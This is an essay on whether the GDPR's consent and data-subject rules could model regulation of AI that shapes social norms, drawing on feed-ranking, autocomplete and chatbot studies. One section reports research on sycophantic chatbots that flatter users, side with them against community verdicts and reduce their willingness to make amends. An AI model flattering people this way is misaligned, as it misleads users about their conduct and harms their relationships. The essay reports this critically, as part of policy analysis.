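# Do the GDPR's Consent and Data-Subject Rules Offer a Model for Regulating AI That Shapes Social Norms?

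## Data protection law, social norms and the question of transfer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. The EU adopted it in 2016, and since May 2018 it has applied to companies, public bodies and most other organisations that handle such information. It gives individuals rights over information about them and places duties on the organisations that use it.

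The GDPR was designed with records in mind. It covers who holds a file on a person, for what purpose, and whether the file is accurate. Many AI systems in daily use also show people what others think, suggest what to write, or keep lonely people company, which may change what their users consider normal or acceptable. Could the GDPR, especially its rules on consent, serve as a model for regulating this influence?

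### Where data protection came from

Data protection began as a response to government databases. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, European governments were setting up or planning central computerised registers of their populations, and legislators wanted to set conditions on how the registers were used. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, according to *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* (Yang and Yan, 2026).

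Also in 1973, an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) published what became known as the fair information principles. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, argued that computers were making it easier for record-keeping systems to affect people and harder for people to affect those systems. The committee proposed five principles. No system of personal records may exist in secret. People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it. They must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. They must also be able to correct mistakes. The organisation must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use and guard against misuse. In these principles, consent serves as a check on the reuse of information that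 an organisation already holds.

The United States applied these principles in earnest only to government and credit reporting. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) explains that European countries extended them to business in general.

A German case then gave data protection a constitutional basis. Parliament had ordered a census, with fines for anyone who refused to answer, and had allowed officials to check the answers against the civil registers. Citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, whose *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* recognised a right to "informational self-determination", under which individuals may in principle decide who learns and uses their personal data. The court reasoned that people will avoid non-conformist behaviour if they worry that somebody may record it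 and keep the record, and that someone who expects the authorities to note who attends a political assembly may stay at home. It considered this harmful to the common good as well as to the individual, because a democracy needs citizens who act and take part.

Here the founders of data protection came close to addressing social norms. The judges of the Federal Constitutional Court described people who conform to existing norms because they feel watched, but a system can change the norms themselves without watching anyone. The court also did not treat personal data as private property. It reasoned that information about a person also reflects social reality, so the person must accept limits in the public interest. It upheld most of the census, struck down the comparison with the registers and most transfers to other authorities, and demanded further safeguards. The census went ahead in 1987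 under a revised law.

By 1990 the European Commission feared that diverging national laws would hinder trade inside the common market. Five years of negotiation produced the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required every member state to legislate. The Directive aimed to protect people and to let personal data move freely within the EU, and the GDPR has kept both aims. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, adopted in 2000 and binding since 2009, made the protection of personal data a right separate from the older right to a private life in Article 7. It requires organisations to process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or on another legitimate basis laid down by law. It also gives people the right to see and correct their data, and requires an independent authority to oversee compliance. The Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012 because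 the Directive had left national laws uneven and enforcement weak. The European Parliament's version drew on almost 4,000 proposed amendments.

Yang and Yan conclude from this history that data protection is distinct from privacy. Privacy law forbids intrusion into a private zone, while data protection law sets conditions on the flow of data, private or not, much as traffic law does for cars. They also think data protection law is better suited to harms that fall on a whole group. Their argument is about how to read and strengthen the law, and they grant that the GDPR fits it imperfectly. The distinction still matters for influence on norms, because no law could sensibly forbid such influence outright, and a workable one would have to set conditions on it.

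A supermarket loyalty card illustrates the GDPR's basic terms. *Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so a card number can qualify even without a name attached. The shopper is the *data subject*, the person to whom the data relate. The supermarket is the *controller*, because it decides why and how to use the data. *Processing* includes recording a purchase, storing the record, sorting shoppers into groups, and passing the list to an advertiser or deleting it. Hoofnagle and colleagues observe that the term covers practically anything one can do with personal data.

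Now suppose that the supermarket adds up its card data and hangs a sign over the milk reading "Most families in this neighbourhood have switched to oat milk." A customer without a card reads the sign and feels slightly awkward about the cow's milk in the basket. The supermarket has processed no data about this customer, who is therefore not a data subject. Yet the sign may have changed the customer's beliefs about what the neighbours do, and perhaps about what they expect.

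### Social norms, legal norms and rules in software

Beliefs of this sort make up a social norm, according to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), she argues that people follow a social norm, such as paying dues, on condition that they hold two expectations. The *empirical* expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The *normative* expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. A convention, such as a way of greeting strangers, needs only the empirical expectation. A moral rule, such as one against cruelty, needs neither, because people who hold it think it binds them whatever others do.

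The definition does not include personal approval. When people's own opinions differ from their normative expectations, Bicchieri predicts that they will follow the expectations. A norm can therefore survive even if most of its followers dislike it, because each sees the others comply, assumes they approve, and keeps quiet. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Game theory helps show how much norms depend on expectations. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, followed by both cooperating, both defecting, and cooperating alone. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get their third choice. A norm of cooperation changes the ranking, because defecting against a cooperator now brings disapproval or worse. Each player now does best by doing whatever the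 other does. The new game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach.

Information about other people can therefore move a group from one outcome to the other without changing anyone's private values, so whoever supplies it has some power over the norm. But Bicchieri adds that people will abandon a norm only if they believe what they are told about others' real views, and also believe that the others will change their behavior and will not punish them for changing theirs.

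The sociologist Talcott Parsons held instead that people absorb norms through socialisation, beginning in the family, and then obey them out of inner conviction. If Parsons was right, a feed or a chatbot could change norms only slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) reviews evidence against this as a general theory: some norms, such as those on smoking in public, have changed abruptly, and beliefs about what others approve of often affect conduct where personal convictions do not. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose account the encyclopedia also describes, think the point of norms is accountability, since a norm entitles people to praise and blame one another. That may well be true of norms in general, but Bicchieri's account is more practical for judging a technology, because researchers can ask people about their expectations before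 and after they use it.

The state issues legal norms explicitly, specifies who must obey them and sets the sanction, and a legislature can repeal them. Social norms grow out of long interaction without an identifiable author, and people enforce them with gossip, ridicule and praise. There is no simple procedure for deliberately changing a social norm, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Ryan Muldoon.

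The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that code regulates conduct online and that programmers choose values when they write it. One of his examples is a digital certificate, which engineers can design to confirm only that a visitor is an adult or to reveal the visitor's name and address too. Grimmelmann objected in *Regulation by Software* (2005) that Lessig had wrongly equated software with physical architecture. Software works by hard rules, may be opaque, can fail suddenly, and leaves people no way to ignore it. People can break a social norm if they accept others' disapproval, but they cannot type into a box that the program has locked.

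Technical rules can give rise to social ones. Hydén (2020), in *AI, Norms, Big Data, and the Law*, distinguishes an algorithm as a technical instruction from the consequences of its use, and calls the norms that arise among those consequences "algo norms". For example, a messaging app may show the sender when the recipient has opened a message. The display is a technical rule. If users come to feel that an opened message deserves a quick answer, that expectation is an algo norm, whether or not the designers wanted it. Hydén worries that this bypasses democracy, because engineers end up setting norms without a parliamentary decision or public debate.

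Hydén's term is looser than Bicchieri's definition because he infers a norm from patterns of behavior. If an app makes everybody check their phones more often, Bicchieri would call that a habit until people began to expect it of one another. A claim that a system has changed a social norm therefore needs evidence about expectations, which counts of clicks or minutes do not provide.

### Two meanings of norm-based regulation

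The term "social-system IT" has no settled definition. Here it means information technology through which people interact, or learn what others do and approve of, so that its design can change social norms. A plainer name is *norm-shaping system*. A discussion page that displays the number of likes meets this definition, with or without AI, but a payroll program does not. A system qualifies if it can change norms, even if it has not yet done so and regardless of what its makers intended.

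"Norm-based regulation" is easier to misread, because it has two natural readings. From here on, it means law built from values. Legislators begin with a value such as autonomy or fairness, turn it into general principles, rights and duties, and leave organisations, regulators and courts to work out how these apply to a particular machine. Much of the GDPR is like this. Article 8 of the Charter calls for "fair" processing, and no list of technical requirements can fully define fairness in a database. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe parts of the GDPR as "principles-based regulation" and say that its lack of specificity baffles American lawyers.

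The same phrase could also suggest law that aims to protect or change social norms, meaning what people expect of one another. A ban on tobacco advertising is partly such a law. A law can have this aim without being built from values, since legislators can write an advertising ban as a precise technical rule. They can also build a data law from values without affecting what anyone regards as normal. The question is therefore whether a law built from values, and written for personal data, can also regulate social norms.

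There is some case for extending the GDPR's approach to AI that shapes social norms. Terms like "fair" can apply beyond databases, and the GDPR already sets conditions on a useful activity, processing personal data, instead of banning it. The judges in Germany's 1983 census case also recognised that the handling of data can make a whole society more timid.

The main difficulty is that the GDPR's rights start from information about an identifiable person, whereas a norm consists of beliefs spread across a group. The shopper with the loyalty card can ask to see the record of purchases and, in some circumstances, have it deleted, but the customer who read the sign can't ask anybody to delete the neighbours' new expectations. Harm is also harder to identify when a system shapes norms. Loss of control over one's own data is at least a rough measure of harm, but people have always shaped one another's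 expectations and could hardly live together otherwise. A law on norm-shaping systems would need some way to tell objectionable influence from the ordinary kind.

### Three test cases

A social media feed ranked for engagement puts the posts that a user is most likely to click, share or answer at the top. The ranking typically draws on the user's clicks and pauses, the records of people who behave similarly, and the posts themselves, so the user, those similar people and whoever wrote the posts are all data subjects. The user learns from the feed what others do and, through likes and angry replies, what they approve of. The feed therefore informs both of Bicchieri's expectations, which rest on a sample that the platform selected to hold attention. This may change the norms of users and of their communities, which include people who have never opened an account.

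An AI writing assistant suggests words or whole sentences while someone drafts an email, a review or an essay. Its suggestions may favour one side of a public question, either because its maker intended that or because its training text did. The assistant needs the draft, and perhaps the writer's earlier documents, but this slant can be the same for every user and independent of their personal data. The suggestions may shift the writer's own opinion. If thousands of writers accept similar suggestions, readers will also see one view more often and may assume that most people hold it. The provider may have no data about those readers.

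A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as a friend, confidant or partner, sometimes daily and for months. Users may tell it about their health, sex lives and quarrels, which gives the provider intimate data about them and about the mothers, colleagues and former partners they mention. The norms most exposed are those of close relationships, such as how quickly a friend should answer or how often a partner may disagree. Bicchieri's definition is hard to meet here because a chatbot does not belong to the user's community. Its endless patience is not evidence of what people do or expect, though the user may come to treat it as evidence, or the chatbot's replies may describe what is normal. If either happens, friends and partners will feel the change because the user now holds them to a new standard, even if they have never used the program.

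## How AI systems change what people take to be normal

An AI system can change what people expect of one another in three ways. *Selection* affects which behaviour they see, *reward* affects which behaviour earns approval, and *suggestion* puts a model's own words or judgments in front of them. An engagement-ranked feed works mostly by selection and reward. A writing assistant works by suggestion. A companion chatbot can also work by suggestion, and it may reward its user with praise.

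Experiments on these routes can measure three outcomes, any one of which can change without the others. Suppose a feed shows someone many insulting replies about politics. The reader may come to dislike the other party more (a change in *attitude*), come to believe that most people insult their opponents and see nothing wrong with it (a change in the *perceived norm*), or start insulting people (a change in *behaviour*). Only the perceived norm corresponds to Bicchieri's expectations.

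### Selection: which behaviour people see

A feed can misrepresent a population even if every post in it is genuine. If 10 of a platform's 100 users are hostile and write ten posts a day each, while the other 90 write one each, the day's output is 100 hostile posts and 90 ordinary ones. If the platform shows all posts equally often, 53% of what people see is hostile, although only 10% of users are. If it shows each hostile post twice as often as an ordinary one, perhaps because angry replies count as engagement, the hostile share rises to 200 out of 290, or 69%.

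In general, suppose that a share *h* of users is hostile, that each of them posts *r* times as often as anyone else, and that the platform shows their posts with weight *w*. Then:

hostile share of what people see = *wrh* / (*wrh* + 1 − *h*)

Most of the distortion in the example comes from the posting rate, *r*, which raises the hostile share from 10% to 53% even without ranking. Doubling *w* adds another 16 points. A plain chronological feed, where *w* is 1, therefore doesn't give readers a fair sample of one another. To bring the hostile share back to 10%, the platform would have to show each hostile post a tenth as often as an ordinary one.

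The formula describes what people see. It predicts what they believe only if they treat each post as a different person's view and don't notice that the same ten accounts wrote more than half of the posts.

Real weights can be smaller than 2. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users of X would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological feed. News organisations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively. Solving the formula for *w* gives about 1.4 for activists and 0.35 for news organisations, although these weights also reflect posts the algorithm adds from accounts the user does not follow.

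The best-known early experiment suggested that such differences don't change people's minds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election campaign. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

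Gauthier and colleagues may have found out why. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to either its chronological or its algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it.

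The accounts people follow probably explain this result. Among participants who had switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not switched. Accounts that users discover through the algorithm stay in their feed after they turn it off, so an experiment that only turns it off will find little effect. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that people who had already been using the chronological feed may react differently. Only 24% of participants had been using that feed, which takes a deliberate choice.

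In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used their own browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention. For the next seven days, one experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed and a parallel experiment added more of them. Each experiment had a control group.

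Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder. During scrolling, anger fell by about five points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about five in the second, but surveys after the experiment found no effect on emotions. Time on the site, likes and reposts did not measurably change.

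Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties, which seems to conflict with this result, but the treatments differed. X's own switch changes the whole feed, adding more entertainment as well as more politics, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to cause hostility.

### Reward: which behaviour earns approval

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define a norm as behaviour that a community's customary pattern of approval and disapproval encourages. On this definition, approval is part of what makes a behaviour a norm, as well as a signal that the norm exists, so other people's reactions are even more central than in Bicchieri's account. If this definition is right, a platform influences norms whenever it influences who gets approval, which it does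 by deciding how many people see a post.

In a classic study of Twitter, *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user's outrage rose by 2–3% the next day they tweeted. The analysis adjusted for how much the person tweeted and for feedback on their other tweets, but it was observational, so it could not establish that the likes and shares caused the increase.

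In two experiments with 120 participants each, people scrolled through twelve tweets from a simulated network they were about to join. For half of them, nine of the tweets expressed outrage; for the rest, none did. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. The twelve tweets were enough to teach them what people on the network seemed to want. On the first choice, before any likes had arrived, those who had seen the outraged feed preferred the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the neutral feed preferred the neutral tweet by odds of less than two to one.

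Likes also affected which tweets participants chose. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes regardless of which feed participants had seen, and both groups chose them more often as the trials went on. The group that had seen the outraged feed learned less from the likes, presumably because they had already learned most of what they needed from the feed. The selection of posts and the likes they earn can therefore partly substitute for each other, so users of a platform that hid its like counts would still learn norms from the posts it displayed.

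These participants knew their task was to please strangers in an artificial network. The experiments show how quickly people can infer a norm from a feed, but provide little evidence about whether they follow it elsewhere.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Such a vote is fairly direct evidence of what other people think one ought to do, so a user who consulted a chatbot instead would often get the wrong idea of the local norm.

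Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person at fault, and saw either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the human verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not to.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects in the imagined quarrel were two to three times as large. The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these effects.

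Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. Because developers train models partly on users' ratings, this creates a second feedback loop in which users' approval makes models more flattering and the flattery convinces users that they have nothing to apologise for.

### Suggestion: which words and judgments a model offers

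People readily adopt a machine's judgment even on trivial matters. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the algorithm's differed from it, compared with 0.3% when the two matched.

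Writing assistants offer judgments less openly, because the text appears to be the user's own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant configured to argue for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely as unassisted writers to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's side. They were also more likely to favor that side in a survey afterwards.

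*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a stronger test, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published in March 2026. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them with the tab key. Another read the same arguments as a list before writing, and a control group had no help. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group's attitudes ended nearly half a point more favourable to testing than the control group's. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone cannot explain the result. Views also shifted among the roughly 30% of the autocomplete group who accepted no suggestions.

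In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

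*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people working with an opinionated assistant, offers a plausible explanation for why a suggestion can influence someone who rejects it. Writers usually search their memories for something to say, but with the assistant they shifted to evaluating and elaborating on its suggestions. A writer can therefore reject every suggested sentence and still spend the whole essay on topics the model chose. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to identify the mechanism, and they mention other possible explanations, such as people inferring their own opinions from what they have just written.

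None of this is yet a change in a norm, but AI-assisted text could also affect what readers believe about other people. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier research in which AI suggestions made Indian authors write about Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. Someone who read many such texts might get a false idea of how Indians see their own customs. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats the distortion as a change in how readers perceive the writers, as well as a change in the text.

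A model's slant can also arise in a way that tests of a single model would miss. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired copies each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five games, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The researchers tested four models, and with each one the whole group settled on a single letter. In Bicchieri's terms, the shared letter is a convention rather than a social norm.

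Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even when the models had shown no preference for any letter at the start. The researchers traced this in a version with only two letters, Q and M. After one game, the copies treated both letters alike, nearly always keeping a letter that had matched and dropping one that had not. After two games, they favored M. A copy that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next 85% of the time, while a copy that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many meetings, this asymmetry led the population to settle on M.

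Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always played the rival letter. The share of these copies needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established.

These games involved no people, and the choice of letter had no stakes. The results matter for human norms only if AI models pass their conventions on to people. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, give some reason to think that machines can influence a group out of proportion to their number. In one experiment they review, a few bots that behaved partly at random helped a network of people to coordinate. Most of their other evidence comes from mathematical models of simple agents. In some of these models, a small fraction of agents that always cooperate can keep cooperation stable.

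### Attitudes, perceived norms and behaviour

Sorting the main results by outcome reveals a gap in the evidence.

| Study | Attitude | Perceived norm | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy views moved 0.12 standard deviations | None reported | More people followed conservative accounts |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth to the other party moved 2 to 2.5 degrees out of 100 | None reported | No measurable change in use of the site |
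| Brady and colleagues, experiments | None reported | Inferred from the first choice of tweet | More outraged tweets chosen when these earned likes |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | People felt about 1 point more in the right, out of 7 | None reported | Intention to make amends only, half a point lower |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, as told by Dolan | Opinions moved nearly half a point out of 5 | None reported | Essays leaned towards the model's side |

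The evidence on attitudes is fairly good. Perceived norms matter most here, but the table's only evidence on them is inferred from what people chose to post in a simulated network. Researchers could fairly easily get better evidence by asking users how many people in their community insult opponents online and how many would disapprove of it.

The gap is even wider for companion chatbots, because Cheng and colleagues tested a single conversation rather than months of companionship. Leibo and colleagues point out, however, that norms among friends and family depend on the history of those particular people, so one person can change them. A user who stopped apologising to their partner might change how the couple handles quarrels, even if nobody else's expectations changed.

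### Small effects and very large audiences

There are good reasons to doubt that any of this matters much. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* points out that the research collaboration with Meta also tried reducing reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, and attitudes stayed the same. The effects researchers do find are small. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of public opinion to about the 55th percentile. Some effects also fade quickly, as the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did, and nobody knows whether the shifts from biased autocomplete last for weeks. The researchers had also instructed those autocomplete assistants to take sides, so their experiments show what a slanted assistant can do, but not how slanted commercial ones are.

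People also choose much of what they see by deciding whom to follow. Brady and colleagues concede that users who express more outrage may seek out more extreme networks in the first place.

The usual reply is that small effects add up across very many people. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* makes a similar point about bias in language models, and notes that typical effects in psychology may be no larger than a correlation of 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The shift on X was small even by this standard.

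The argument from scale is sound only if an AI system influences its users in the same direction. If a feed makes some users more conservative and others more liberal, the average view may not move at all. An assistant that gives millions of people the same slant is more likely to change norms, provided the shift in their views lasts long enough to affect what they do.

The algorithm influences users' choices, which weakens the objection from choice. The users whom Gauthier and colleagues switched to the algorithmic feed chose for themselves to follow conservative activists, but they did so after the algorithm had shown them the posts.

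Small effects can also become large ones through norms. Bicchieri's condition that *enough* others follow the rule implies a threshold. Suppose that readers of the imaginary platform begin to treat insults as normal once more than half of what they see is hostile. Raising the weight on hostile posts from 0.8 to 1 takes the hostile share from 47% to 53%, which crosses the threshold. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 then has no further effect on the norm. Real people have different thresholds, which would make the change more gradual. Still, the average shift in attitudes over a few weeks is a poor guide to a system's effect on a norm and could overstate or understate it.

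## How the GDPR turns values into duties, and when they apply

Suppose the provider of a companion chatbot wants to choose a user's ads based on what the user has told the chatbot about a divorce. Whether the GDPR allows this depends on a chain of rules that starts from a value, in this case autonomy, and ends with a fine for breaking them.

Article 8 of the EU's Charter brings in autonomy through consent, the only legal basis it names, though it does not use the word "autonomy". Article 5 of the GDPR then requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, and under Article 6 it is lawful only if at least one of six legal bases applies. If the provider relies on consent, Article 7 requires it to be able to prove that the user agreed and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Meeting these duties takes some engineering, such as a switch in the settings and a block that stops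 the advertising system from accessing the chats of anyone whose switch is off. Article 25 requires technical measures of this sort but lets the provider choose which ones to use. A provider that uses the chats without a valid basis risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is half that if the provider fails only to take the technical measures.

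Article 5 contains seven principles:

- *Lawfulness, fairness and transparency*: the controller needs a legal basis, must treat people fairly and must be open about what it does.
- *Purpose limitation*: it collects data for specified purposes and does not reuse them for incompatible ones.
- *Data minimisation*: it uses only the data that the purpose requires.
- *Accuracy*: it keeps the data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
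- *Storage limitation*: it keeps data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- *Integrity and confidentiality*: it guards the data against misuse, loss and damage.
- *Accountability*: it is responsible for all of this and must be able to demonstrate it.

The six legal bases in Article 6 are:

- *Consent*: the data subject has agreed to the processing for a specific purpose.
- *Contract*: the processing is necessary for a contract with the data subject.
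- *Legal obligation*: the processing is necessary to comply with a law.
- *Vital interests*: the processing is necessary to protect somebody's life.
- *Public task*: the processing is necessary for official duties or work in the public interest.
- *Legitimate interests*: the processing is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party, and the data subject's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

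The meaning of autonomy narrows as the value becomes a legal duty and then a product setting. At first it could mean a person's freedom to form opinions and run their own life. In Article 6 it means a decision about one purpose for which a company uses data, and in the settings menu that decision is a switch. A user could turn off every switch, and the chatbot could still tell them after each quarrel that they had nothing to apologise for.

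### Consent as a legal power

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld published a vocabulary that helps to describe what the switch does. He held that legal positions come in pairs. If the chatbot provider has a *duty* to correct a user's record, the user has a *claim* to have it corrected. A *power* is the ability to change legal positions by a suitable act. For example, a customer who accepts a shopkeeper's offer creates a duty to pay and a duty to hand over the goods. Hohfeld called the other party's exposure to such a change a *liability*, a term that here has nothing to do with damages.

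Consent is a power to change the provider's duties. Until the user agrees, the provider must keep its advertising system out of the chats, unless another legal basis applies. Agreement lifts this duty for the stated purpose, and withdrawal restores it for the future. Krog, in *Consent, its modalities, dynamics and record-keeping*, also describes a legal power to grant, refuse or terminate a permission, but refusal changes nothing, so it is a decision not to use the power.

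This power does not let users release the provider from its duties to keep data secure and treat people fairly, whatever they consent to. Users also have no comparable power over the system's influence. Someone who uses a slanted writing assistant can change what its provider may do with their drafts, but withdrawing consent does not oblige the provider to stop the assistant from suggesting one side of a question.

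Rules of this kind are regular enough for a computer to check some of them. van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *eFLINT*, used Hohfeld's pairs to design a programming language for legal norms, and tried it on the GDPR as part of a project with two banks that were willing to share customer data. Put into plain English, their two rules on consent look roughly like this:

```
GIVE CONSENT
  who acts:       the data subject
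  towards whom:   the controller
  possible when:  no such consent exists yet
  result:         a consent now exists, for this subject,
                  this controller and this purpose

COLLECT PERSONAL DATA
  who acts:       the controller
  towards whom:   the data subject
  possible when:  a matching consent exists, and the data
                  are accurate for the purpose
  result:         the program records the processing
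```

The first rule is the power, and the second contains the permission it creates. If the chatbot user has consented to model training but the provider collects the chats for advertising, the program searches its list of current facts for a consent matching the user, provider and purpose, finds none, and reports a violation. A company can also run the check beforehand and block the collection.

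Correction also involves a claim and a duty. When the data subject demands a correction, the controller has a duty to make it, and violates that duty by causing what the GDPR calls "undue delay". The program cannot determine when a delay becomes undue or whether the data are accurate. Both facts have to come from outside the program, the first from a person or a timer that a person has set. The same would be true of "fair" in Article 5 and of "necessary", which occurs in five of the six legal bases. A programmer could easily add a fact called *necessary*, but somebody would still have to decide whether the provider needs the chats.

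The printed rules simplify consent too. They contain no act for withdrawing it and no legal basis other than consent, although van Binsbergen and colleagues note that others exist. Both gaps would be easy to fill, but it would be much harder to make the program check whether the user agreed freely and understood the request.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2023), in *Beyond the GDPR?*, objects more generally to writing rules as code. She argues that a computer operates on relations between signs, whereas meaning arises where language meets the world. This objection has less force against eFLINT than against a program meant to replace a judge, because eFLINT's designers leave people to decide which legal category a real-world event falls under, a step they call *qualification*. Their example is a raised arm, which counts as a request to speak in a classroom and as a bid at an auction.

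### Open terms and social norms

People at an auction know what a raised arm means because they know the norms of auctions. Similarly, a regulator deciding whether a company acted fairly needs some knowledge of what people in that setting expect of one another. Open terms such as "fairly" therefore bring social norms into the GDPR, although no legislator wrote those norms down.

This happens most visibly under legitimate interests. According to a recital, a paragraph of the law's explanatory preamble, controllers should consider the data subject's "reasonable expectations" given their relationship. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position on amending the GDPR, repeats the test for AI development. It would also have companies consider whether their interest benefits "society at large".

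An expectation can be a prediction or a demand, which is roughly Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations. If the law meant predictions, a company could make a practice lawful by repeating it until everybody expected it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, avoided this result in a 2023 judgment against Meta, holding that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. Most users had presumably seen such advertising for years, so the Court can hardly have meant a prediction.

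Demands can also change, and a norm-shaping system may itself change them. Suppose companion chatbots pass users' confidences to advertisers for ten years, and users come to think that companions normally do this and are entitled to. A practice that would fail the test today might then pass, partly because of the product being tested.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, on norms of this kind. She set it out in a 2004 article and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist in confidence. Sending the same diagnosis to the patient's employer changes only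 the recipient, but it breaches the norms of medicine.

For Nissenbaum, consent is only one of the terms on which information can pass. The GDPR gives it more weight, so for the user with the divorce, much would depend on whether they had validly agreed to the advertising. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the main question would be what people owe someone who confides in them, and clicking a button does not settle that. But it may be hard to say whether talking to a commercial chatbot belongs to the setting of friendship or shopping.

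Nissenbaum also partly addresses the problem of norms that drift. She presumes established norms are sound, but a critic can still judge a practice by whether it serves the purposes of the setting and wider moral and political values. The purposes of friendship probably change more slowly than people's phone habits. Still, her theory concerns information about people, and a slanted suggestion has a sender and a recipient but need not be about anyone.

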